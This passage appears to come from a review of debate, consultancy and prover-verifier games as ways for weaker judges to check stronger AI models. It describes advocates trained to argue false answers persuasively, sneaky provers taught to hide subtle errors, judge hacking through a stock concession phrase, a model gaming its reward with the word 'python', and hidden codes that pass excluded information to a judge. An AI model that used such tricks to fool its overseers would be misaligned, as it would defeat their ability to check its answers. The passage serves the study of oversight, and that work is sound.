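Most of the proposed answers were right, so plain accuracy would flatter a judge who accepted everything. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

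F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the right answers the judge accepted, FP the wrong answers it accepted, and FN the right answers it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 score and the matching score for "incorrect". If 74% of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

Debate produced a higher macro-F1 than consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The gain was 14.0 points for Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, 14.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. The difference was not significant for gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, or for Qwen3.5-35B with the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

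The rates at which the judge accepted right answers and wrong answers matter more for training. The table below gives rough estimates of these rates, based on the published error rates. It omits the Gemini pair because its proposed answers sometimes differed between formats.

| Proposer and judge | Answer alone: right / wrong accepted | Consultancy: right / wrong accepted | Debate: right / wrong accepted |
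|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 94% / 64% | 95% / 61% | 95% / 33% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 65% / 41% | 96% / 70% | 99% / 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 95% / 40% | 93% / 42% | 95% / 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 79% / 32% | 84% / 38% | 88% / 43% |

With the larger Qwen models, the critic roughly halved the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. Opus 4.5, judging alone, rejected a third of the right answers. Hearing the proposer's defence nearly eliminated these rejections, but it also led the judge to accept 70% of the wrong answers. Debate kept the improvement on right answers and reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 47%.

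Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two things are true. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true of the stronger model in all five pairs.

In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Their judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. These figures come from an AI reviewer's reading of a sample of transcripts, and nobody has compared its ratings with a person's.

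Two of the debates show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes, but it allowed some sums that were too small to be possible. The Qwen judge accepted the program at first. After the critic explained the true minimum, the judge made up a new test case and found the error. In the other, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the answer was 1. The critic named that input, but the gpt-oss judge cited a nonexistent line of code that handled it and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

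A further test supports the idea that the critic needs an advantage. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate's score hardly changed, so the lead shrank mainly because the stronger judge did better in consultancy. The lead also fell, to 7.3 points, when they gave the original judge a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had led it to reject too many correct answers in consultancy.

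Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. The critic also had an easier job than Bob in the DeepMind run, because its instructions said it could win by agreeing with a correct answer, whereas Bob gains only when the judge doubts Alice. The companion post *When does debate help a weak judge* acknowledges that the experiment's format is not adversarial. The results show what a judge can do with a critic who is trying to be right, and a critic trained to win may be less useful.

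Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, the later speeches changed at most about 6% of verdicts. Someone who only wants to label answers could leave out the later speeches, although they might still be useful in training.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of rival statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the 507 human participants across all the study's conditions began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

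The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group had started lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

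The AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy when nobody had given them a false belief.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

In another condition, the judge's prompt gave it a true or false belief about the topic, with instructions to answer from that point of view but to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. Debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this condition, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Some of these judges may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view. Combining the verdicts of three or seven AI judges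 did not significantly improve accuracy.

The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes how much judges improved. But a reward depends on their final accuracy, and most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people by the end. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so debate had little to add. That advantage would disappear on questions whose answers nobody has published. The study's statements also tested knowledge more than reasoning, and no outside experts checked them.

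### How often the honest side must win

An advocate who can choose between two sides has a reason to choose the honest one if it wins more than half of the time. In the debates above, human judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, so an advocate would have won 15 percentage points more often by defending it than by defending the false one. With the AI judge of Khan and colleagues, which chose the true side 76% of the time, the difference would have been 52 points.

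No such 50% threshold applies to a proposer whose answer the judge accepts or rejects. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, and a share q of the proposer's attempts are wrong. Under the update rule that subtracts the group's average reward, the expected scores are

right answer: q × (a − b)

wrong answer: −(1 − q) × (a − b)

Training favours right answers whenever a, the share of right answers the judge accepts, is larger than b, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. A judge who accepts 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gives useful rewards, but a judge who accepts 95% of both doesn't favour right answers at all. With the larger Qwen models, a − b was about 0.35 in consultancy and 0.62 in debate. On a problem where 26% of attempts are wrong, a wrong answer would score −0.26 on average after consultancy and −0.46 after debate.

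Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this threshold by training a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model improved when a was larger than b and got worse when b was larger. In their theory, random errors only slow learning as long as a stays above b, but slower learning can still mean a worse result in a training run of limited length. When a exceeded b by 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most of the errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 if most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

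A positive gap does not make a critic like Bob honest, because training still rewards whichever critique of a correct solution most misleads the judge. The same is true for an advocate assigned a false side.

The average gap can also hide a trick that almost always works. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the reward program wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the same trick no longer gave the model an advantage when it worked only half of the time, and the model learned almost normally. Honest answers therefore have to win more often than the best trick the advocate can find, which is harder than beating the average wrong answer.

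A judge's accuracy before the advocate is trained can't show whether the judge will pass that test, because the advocate's answers change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a much stronger one.

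## Training advocates to win from assigned sides

Two early projects, one at Anthropic in 2023 and one at New York University in 2024, trained language models to win debates and measured how the judge's accuracy changed. Both used questions about stories the judge could not read and assigned each advocate one of two answers to defend. In each project, a single model played both advocates, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time during training.

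This training rewards the model as much for a persuasive falsehood as for a persuasive truth, which seems an odd way to get honest arguments. The researchers hoped that practice would strengthen arguments for true answers more than for false ones, so that the judge would make fewer mistakes.

### The advocates and the judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael took the questions for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* from the harder part of the QuALITY reading test. One advocate defended the correct answer and the other the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as most tempting. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a reply. The judge named a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

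The advocates were copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in a version that could process a whole story. It debated poorly at first, and in sample transcripts it opened with "Ladies and gentlemen" and quoted nothing from the story. The researchers therefore began with supervised training, teaching the model to imitate 2,574 speeches from older debates. About a fifth came from debates between people, and the rest were GPT-4-Turbo speeches that Khan and colleagues had selected as the most persuasive of 32 attempts.

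The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Initially, it was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained it further on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, labelled with human judges' verdicts and confidence. It therefore learned to predict human verdicts rather than correct answers, and roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. They kept the judge fixed while training the advocates.

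### Turning the judge's confidence into an update

The second stage used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Standard DPO uses only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge's confidence, so they changed the method to account for how much better the better response was.

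Both speeches in a pair defend the same side of the same question. If the judge's confidence in that side is C₀ with one speech and C₁ with the other, the target preference for the first speech is

P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The constant γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how much a difference in confidence counts.

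The model's own preference depends on how far training has moved the probability of each speech:

P_θ = σ(β × [log(π_θ(y₀) / π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁) / π_ref(y₁))])

In this formula, π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model, its version before DPO, writes it. The constant β, which was 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from the reference. Training then minimises

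L = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) + α × S

The first two terms are the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the model's preference matches the target. S is a supervised loss that falls as the better speech becomes more likely, and α = 0.005 keeps its influence small. (The paper prints the last term as α times the probability of the better speech, which would have the opposite effect if training minimised it, but the accompanying text describes a supervised loss.)

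To collect pairs, the training program picks one advocate as the target and has it write two versions of every speech, while its opponent writes one. The two opening speeches each lead to two replies, which makes four debates for the judge to score. Suppose the target is defending a false answer and the judge's confidence in it is as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Opening speech | Reply | Judge's confidence in the target's answer |
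|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.40 |
| A | A2 | 0.30 |
| B | B1 | 0.20 |
| B | B2 | 0.10 |

An opening speech's score is the average score of the debates that contain it, so A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.15. The target preference for A is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Before DPO, the model's preference is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.69. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the two log ratios differ by 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8, which makes A about 16 times more likely relative to B than it was at the start. The replies in each pair differ by 0.10, so the target is 0.67 and the better reply becomes about four times more likely relative to the other. Standard DPO would set the target at 1 for all three pairs and keep increasing the difference between the log ratios.

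The judge rejects the false answer in all four debates, but the update still makes the advocate better at defending it. The target depends only on the difference between the two confidences, so confidences of 0.85 and 0.65 for a true answer would produce the same target as 0.35 and 0.15.

Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, with the target defending each answer in turn. Advocates rewarded with the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence narrowly lost to those trained on the plain confidence.

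### A small gain for the judge

Training made the advocates better at winning. Against an average opponent from the same training run, the model's win rate rose from 31% after supervised training to 67% at the end of training, and the final version beat the supervised one in 82.5% of debates.

To measure judge accuracy, Arnesen and colleagues had each version debate a copy of itself on 433 questions kept out of training, and counted the share of debates won by the side defending the correct answer. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the supervised one, a statistically significant difference. Both sides had become more persuasive, but the side defending the correct answer had improved slightly more.

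The consultants, which trained without an opponent, also became more persuasive. The judge accepted the supervised consultant's answer 36% of the time and the final consultant's about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. A consultant defends the true answer in half of its sessions, so this means the judge's acceptance of true and false answers rose by about the same amount.

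### What two sides add, and what an opponent adds

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways, so Arnesen and colleagues tested two more versions of consultancy to separate the effects of these differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant has seen the other's. All three versions use the same consultant model, trained to win on its own.

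| Format | What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, scored separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with replies | 77% |

The gain from single to ensembled consultancy shows the value of hearing a case for each answer. Suppose a trusting judge has 0.8 confidence in the true answer after hearing a consultant argue for it, and 0.7 confidence in the false answer after hearing a consultant argue for that one. The second verdict is wrong on its own, but it leaves 0.3 for the true answer. Averaging 0.3 with 0.8 gives 0.55, so the true answer wins. Double consultancy improves on this by letting the judge compare the two cases directly.

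The last two points could come from the replies or from training against an opponent. To find out which, Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models that gave only one speech each. Without replies, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the advocates learned to argue. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training, but from halfway through it was more accurate with the debate models than with the consultants, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant.

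This suggests that training against an opponent improved the arguments even when the advocates never answered each other. But giving the judge both sides, without any debate training, accounted for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The best reason to train advocates by debate is therefore that only in debate did more training reliably help the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the gain was limited to easy questions. They asked the supervised model which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the correct one 66% of the time. On those questions, the judge was right in 82.5% of debates. Where the model picked the wrong answer, the judge was right in 65.7% of debates, compared with 56.7% of single consultancies. Accuracy rose with the advocates' skill in both groups.

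The second group separates truth from sincerity, because the advocate with the true answer was defending an answer the model would not have chosen. That advocate usually won anyway. But the model's choice is only a rough guide to what it had most reason to believe, because it was trained to defend answers rather than pick them.

### More quotation, little refutation

The clearest change in the debate speeches was a 96% increase in quoted words from the supervised model to the final model. The consultant quoted 70% less, although this result was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from the first. In one published sample, the trained consultant gave the same speech twice, word for word.

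The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Arnesen and colleagues compared each version's win rate under the training judge with its win rate under an unmodified GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned more than the debaters did about what appealed specifically to the training judge, a form of judge hacking.

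Quoting more did not make the speeches faithful to the text. In one sample debate, the question was whether the hero of a story wanted his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The story better supports the first answer, and he has rehearsed asking her to be "provisionally mine". The trained advocate for lasting marriage presented his remark that he would need a wife for "at least a year or two" as proof of long-term commitment. It also filled space with a passage about him kicking a lift door. Its opponent replied that the remark was not in the story, and then quoted the same words as the correct version.

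Both sides used real quotations, which a program had marked as genuine for the judge. One side drew a misleading conclusion from its quotation and the other made a false accusation. The researchers chose the sample questions at random, so they probably did not pick an unusually bad debate. The 96% figure combines speeches for true and false answers, so it doesn't show whether the true side found better evidence or both sides just quoted more.

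Refutation seems to have helped the judges very little, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to help a lot. Judges were as accurate after one speech from each side as after two. In another sample debate, about how often two passengers meet, one trained advocate used its reply mainly to repeat that the opponent's argument was flawed. The experiment doesn't show whether the advocates were bad at answering each other or the judges made little use of their answers.

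This matters for an objection to the approach, that rewarding a model for winning will teach it to lie and manipulate. When a listener raised it after the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the paper's authors, replied that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point out such behaviour, and that the judge could refuse to accept arguments made in bad faith. His experiment gives little evidence that the trained advocates could point out each other's lies and manipulation.

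### Anthropic's earlier attempt

A year earlier, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described a similar project that used versions of Claude 2. Each advocate gave one speech without seeing its opponent's, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other over several rounds.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. The winner received the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, and the loser received the negative of that difference. If the judge gave the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the rewards would be +0.85 and −0.85. Reinforcement learning then updated the same model on both speeches.

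This judge learned from the true answers during the run, unlike the judge at New York University. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from getting better at answering without the arguments.

The rise resembles the later 4-point gain but reflects a different effect. Radhakrishnan averaged the accuracy of each version of the judge over the full range of advocates, so the figures show the effect of training the judge. The advocates also learned to win more often, but stronger advocates had no strong effect on the accuracy of any given version of the judge. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models of the time had limited abilities.

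The amount of quotation stayed roughly constant in the Anthropic run but nearly doubled in the later one, which may be part of the explanation. Llama-3-8B began as a weak debater with much to gain from quoting more, and Claude 2 may have had less room to improve in this way. But the projects also used different training methods, judges and numbers of speeches, so we can't tell the cause from this comparison.

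In a comment on the update, Radhakrishnan described an early case of judge hacking. Before the team began training the judge, the advocate learned to open its arguments for the wrong answer with a stock concession that the other answer might look right "at first glance", but that a closer look favoured its own. The judge favoured arguments that used this phrase. Training the judge alongside the advocates solved the problem, but this required questions with known answers.

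### Why equal practice could favour the truth

Neither project rewarded the advocates for telling the truth, so any help for the judge had to come from a difference between the two sides. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, make this easier to see. Khan and colleagues gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The probability that the true side wins is then

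1 / (1 + 10^((E_false − E_true) / 400))

If practice adds 100 points to both ratings, the judge's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only if the true side's lead grows. For example, a lead of 191 points gives an accuracy of 75%, and a lead of 230 gives 79%.

Some ways of persuading a judge, such as a confident tone or constant repetition, work equally well for any answer. In a debate between two copies of one model, both sides learn these tricks and neither gains an advantage. But the story usually contains more support for the true answer, so a model that gets better at searching it for evidence gains more when it has the true side. Arnesen and colleagues add that an unsupported claim may look weaker next to an opponent's well-supported one. A consultant has no opponent for the judge to compare it with, so these tricks can keep earning rewards.

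Khan and colleagues held a tournament of 20 advocates made from four language models using methods such as best-of-N. As predicted, every model was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that all their advocates did better when arguing for the correct answer. But the choice of advocate made less difference to the judge's accuracy when the judge already had all the evidence. The case for equal practice is therefore strongest where the advocates can show the judge evidence it lacks.

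Lone consultants showed the opposite pattern in Khan and colleagues' experiments. As the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve the false arguments, partly through deceptive approaches.

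### What could undo the advantage

The same thing could happen in debate. A model that has learned to be honest may argue badly for false answers, which helps the judge, and training it to argue both sides could remove that weakness. In the 2024 run the true side still gained more, but the run was short and the model was small. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, which might not have this weakness to begin with.

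Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are less persuasive when they argue against their own views, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated both sides of these questions. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand.

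This supports the idea that sincere arguments have an advantage. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments outside the debates, without knowing the models' views, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may call for more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, and they cite research showing that people find deception easier with practice. Nobody knows whether this carries over to AI models. If it does, training on assigned sides would make deception easier for them by giving them that practice. The experiment involved no training, and its questions had no correct answers, so it could not measure the effect on a judge's accuracy.

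Sincerity also helps the judge only when the advocate's beliefs are right. Carro and colleagues point out that an advocate that believes a false answer may defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the true one.

The advantage can also disappear for reasons unrelated to belief. Anthropic's stock phrase appeared specifically in arguments for wrong answers, so it did not cancel out between the two sides. A gap in skill can have the same effect. Radhakrishnan found that the judge's accuracy fell sharply when one advocate was much stronger than the other. Self-play avoids this only while both sides use the same model. An advocate that could invent evidence would be harder still to beat, so both projects had a program check quotations against the story.

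Assigned sides also require someone to supply the answers. In these experiments, one of the two answers was always correct. On a question nobody can answer, both might be wrong, and the reward would favour whichever was easier to defend. In his talk, Michael called the problem of choosing between two wrong answers "a little bit underexplored".

He also pointed out a larger gap, which was that the research had made supervisors more accurate, while the aim is to train models that give accurate answers themselves. An advocate that is always assigned its answer gets no practice in choosing one. Neither project reports whether practice in defending false answers affected the models' honesty outside debates. Later training moved to open-ended problems in which the proposer writes its own answer, as in the run by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind.

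## Training an honest advocate alongside a deceptive one

Training on assigned sides rewards an advocate for winning whether its side is true or false. Researchers who know the right answers can build them into the reward instead. One advocate then gets the most reward for convincing the judge of a correct answer, and another for convincing it of an incorrect one. The judge uses the known answers to learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. These methods are called prover-verifier games, where the advocates are the provers and the judge is the verifier. The judge usually reads one prover's message without a reply from an opponent, so it has to rely on its training to detect lies.

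### How a helpful advocate and its judge can cheat

If a judge trains with a helpful advocate but no deceptive one, the two can learn to reach correct verdicts from worthless evidence. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The judge, Arthur, has to decide whether a picture shows a boat or an island, but he sees only the part selected by an advocate, Merlin, who knows the answer and wants Arthur to get it right. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture, so neither is evidence for either answer. But Merlin can learn to send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur can learn this code and always answer correctly.

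A second advocate, Morgana, breaks the code. She selects the part of the picture most likely to make Arthur give the wrong answer, and Arthur doesn't know which of the two sent it. He may also answer "Don't know". Training minimises

L = −(1 − γ) log A(correct | Merlin's part) − γ log [A(correct | Morgana's part) + A(don't know | Morgana's part)]

A is the probability that Arthur assigns to an answer, and γ is the weight given to his resisting Morgana. Merlin learns to reduce the first term, and Morgana learns to increase the second.

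Suppose that when Arthur sees sky, he gives "island" a probability of 0.90 and "boat" and "Don't know" 0.05 each. His loss before weighting is 0.11 when Merlin sends sky from an island picture, but 2.30 when Morgana sends it from a boat picture. If he instead gives "Don't know" 0.90 and the other two answers 0.05 each, his loss against Morgana falls to 0.05, but his loss with Merlin rises to 3.00. No response to sky keeps both losses low, so Merlin has to find something that appears in only one kind of picture.

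Wäldchen and colleagues also tested this on census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show him one fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin used an arbitrary code, showing education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could discriminate without being shown anyone's sex. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty stopped him, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance. Morgana exposes arbitrary codes but not proxies that correlate with the answer, so the researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records to keep Merlin from using them as real evidence of sex.

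Even with Morgana, a high success rate does not prove that each piece of evidence is informative. In an example with six different fish and six different fruits, each picture in the first class shows either a single fish or all six fruits, and each picture in the second shows either a single fruit or all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class. Merlin can still use any fish to indicate the first class and any fruit to indicate the second, and this strategy fails on only two of the 14 pictures.

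For two equally common classes and a Morgana as capable as Merlin, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s)

Precision is the average chance that another picture with the same feature belongs to the same class. ε_c is how often Arthur fails with Merlin's evidence, ε_s is how often Morgana fools him, and κ measures how unevenly features cluster between the classes. In the fish example, both error rates are 1/7 and κ is 6, so the formula guarantees a precision of only 36%, while the actual precision is 50%. With the same error rates and a κ of 1, the formula would guarantee 71%.

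In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger images by having the advocates select from concepts found in the picture instead of from its pixels. They note that neither κ nor Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's can generally be estimated from data, so they use the theory as motivation and do not measure the guarantee in their experiments.

### Why the judge has to commit first

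Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the general form of the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A single prover always argues for "yes", and the judge tries to give the right answer, so the prover is helpful when the answer is yes and deceptive when it is no. They compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who settles on a strategy first and in when the players learn the question.

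If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send the judge messages that carry no information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" half the time, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "yes". If the prover's messages let the judge become 99% sure of the right answer, its loss is almost zero when that answer is "yes" but 4.6 when it is "no", an average of 2.3. If its messages are useless, the judge stays at 50% and the loss is only 0.69 each time. Anil and colleagues call this flooding the zone, after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much noise that people stop trying to find the truth.

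If the judge commits to a strategy first, it can decide to say yes only when it receives a valid proof, so the prover does best by supplying one whenever it can. When both players choose at once, the judge may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send useful messages. The judge must also commit before it sees the question, because otherwise it could choose to always give that question's answer. Of the eight versions, only the two that meet both conditions have no bad equilibria.

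One experiment used small red and blue images containing a plus sign in one of the two colours. The judge could examine only part of the image, so the prover sent it coordinates. When the image contained a blue plus, the prover pointed to it; otherwise, it pointed to the patch that looked most like one. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the judge and trained the prover further against it. The judge still accepted every true claim and no false ones, whereas a judge trained with a purely helpful prover accepted every false claim.

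These were toy problems, and the theory has limits too. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that relaxing the original restrictions on the players' strategies breaks the link between equilibria and reliable proofs. They restore it with a game in which the prover and judge exchange several messages and their losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. The worst case matters because a judge that is right on average may still have a few questions on which a prover can always fool it.

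### Training in rounds on school mathematics

A team at OpenAI brought the game to language models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, wanted a model's solutions to be legible, meaning clear enough for a person or a weaker model to check. They define checkability by two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the judge accepts it.
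- **Soundness:** the judge rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family can write.

Real models cannot meet either standard perfectly, so the team looked for a helpful prover that was usually right and a judge that was hard to fool.

The problems were grade-school mathematics questions, plus about 100,000 more written by ChatGPT. Half were used to train the prover and half to train the judge. The prover and judge were both versions of GPT-4, but the main judge had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts. The sneaky prover was told to include a subtle flaw that would change the answer, and this was presented as a study aid.

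Each round began with training the judge on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. If V is the judge's score for a solution, its loss for a pair is

−log σ(V_correct − V_incorrect)

plus a small penalty on V², which keeps the scores centred near zero. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would train the judge to prefer incorrect solutions.) If the judge scores the correct solution 1.0 and the incorrect one −0.6, the loss is 0.18. If it scores the incorrect one 1.4, the loss is 0.91, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

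The team then used reinforcement learning to train the prover against this judge. In the next round, they reset both models to their original weights, keeping only the solutions from all the earlier provers, and trained a new judge on these solutions. Each new judge therefore learned about both the old and the recent tricks that had fooled its predecessors.

A study cited by Gupta and Joshi gives good reason to retrain the judge. In that study, a reward model for individual reasoning steps, trained in advance, became less accurate as reinforcement learning changed the solutions it had to score. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains a model to tell machine-written solutions from human ones, also mixes old samples with new ones to limit forgetting.

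### Three ways to reward the provers

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. In each, V is the judge's score, and a solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or incorrect and the prover is sneaky.

- **Signed relative convincingness** first subtracts the average score of the batch of solutions. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role, and loses the difference if it does not. Any other solution earns −1.
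- **Correctness-gated convincingness** pays V if the solution fits the role and −2 if it does not.
- **Convincingness alone** pays V, whatever the role and whether or not the solution is correct.

Suppose the judge scores four solutions to one problem, with an average of 0.5. The table gives each solution's reward in both roles.

| Solution | Judge's score | Signed: helpful | Signed: sneaky | Gated: helpful | Gated: sneaky | Convincingness alone: either role |
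|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −2 | 1.0 |
| B, incorrect | 1.4 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C, correct | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| D, incorrect | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

A reward based only on convincingness is highest for B, an incorrect solution, because the judge rates it most convincing. The other two rewards also use the known answer, so the helpful prover gets its highest reward for A and the sneaky prover for B.

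The gated reward fits the theory better than the signed reward does. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound ones if two conditions hold. The first is that every solution that fits its role earns more than every solution that does not. The second is that, among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more. The signed reward breaks the first condition because, in the helpful role, the correct solution C earns slightly less than the incorrect solution B.

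In practice, the signed reward worked better. Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but only slowly learned to make them convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the judge could recognise who was writing without checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training with the gated reward. With the signed reward, it could tell them apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but only at about chance level in the last.

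The rewards in the table may explain this. Under the signed reward, a sneaky prover loses only 0.5 for a convincing correct solution but 1 for an unconvincing wrong one, so it has a reason to keep writing like the helpful prover until it finds a mistake that the judge misses. The gated reward penalizes the correct solution more, at −2 compared with −0.6 for the wrong one. But the team tuned its training mixture for the signed reward and says better settings might have helped the gated one.

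When they rewarded the prover only for being convincing, its accuracy eventually fell below 20% in each round. At that point they stopped and trained a new judge on the prover's solutions. Later judges generally took longer to fool.

### Accuracy and subtler mistakes

Kirchner and colleagues compared their method with training a prover only to reach the right answer. That prover became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways and later wrote mostly unintelligible text. The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent, but it was less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

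Some of the loss may come from the judge's mistakes. Solution C in the table is correct, but the helpful prover earns −1 for it because the judge finds it unconvincing. Such mistakes may be most common on problems where a correct solution is hardest to find. One judge that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

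Sharing weights between the two provers probably also did some harm. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, just as the sneaky one was learning to give wrong answers, and Kirchner and colleagues name the shared weights as a possible cause. Sharing also made the judge's progress harder to interpret. The sneaky prover took longer to fool the judge in later rounds, but this may have been because the helpful role was slowing it down.

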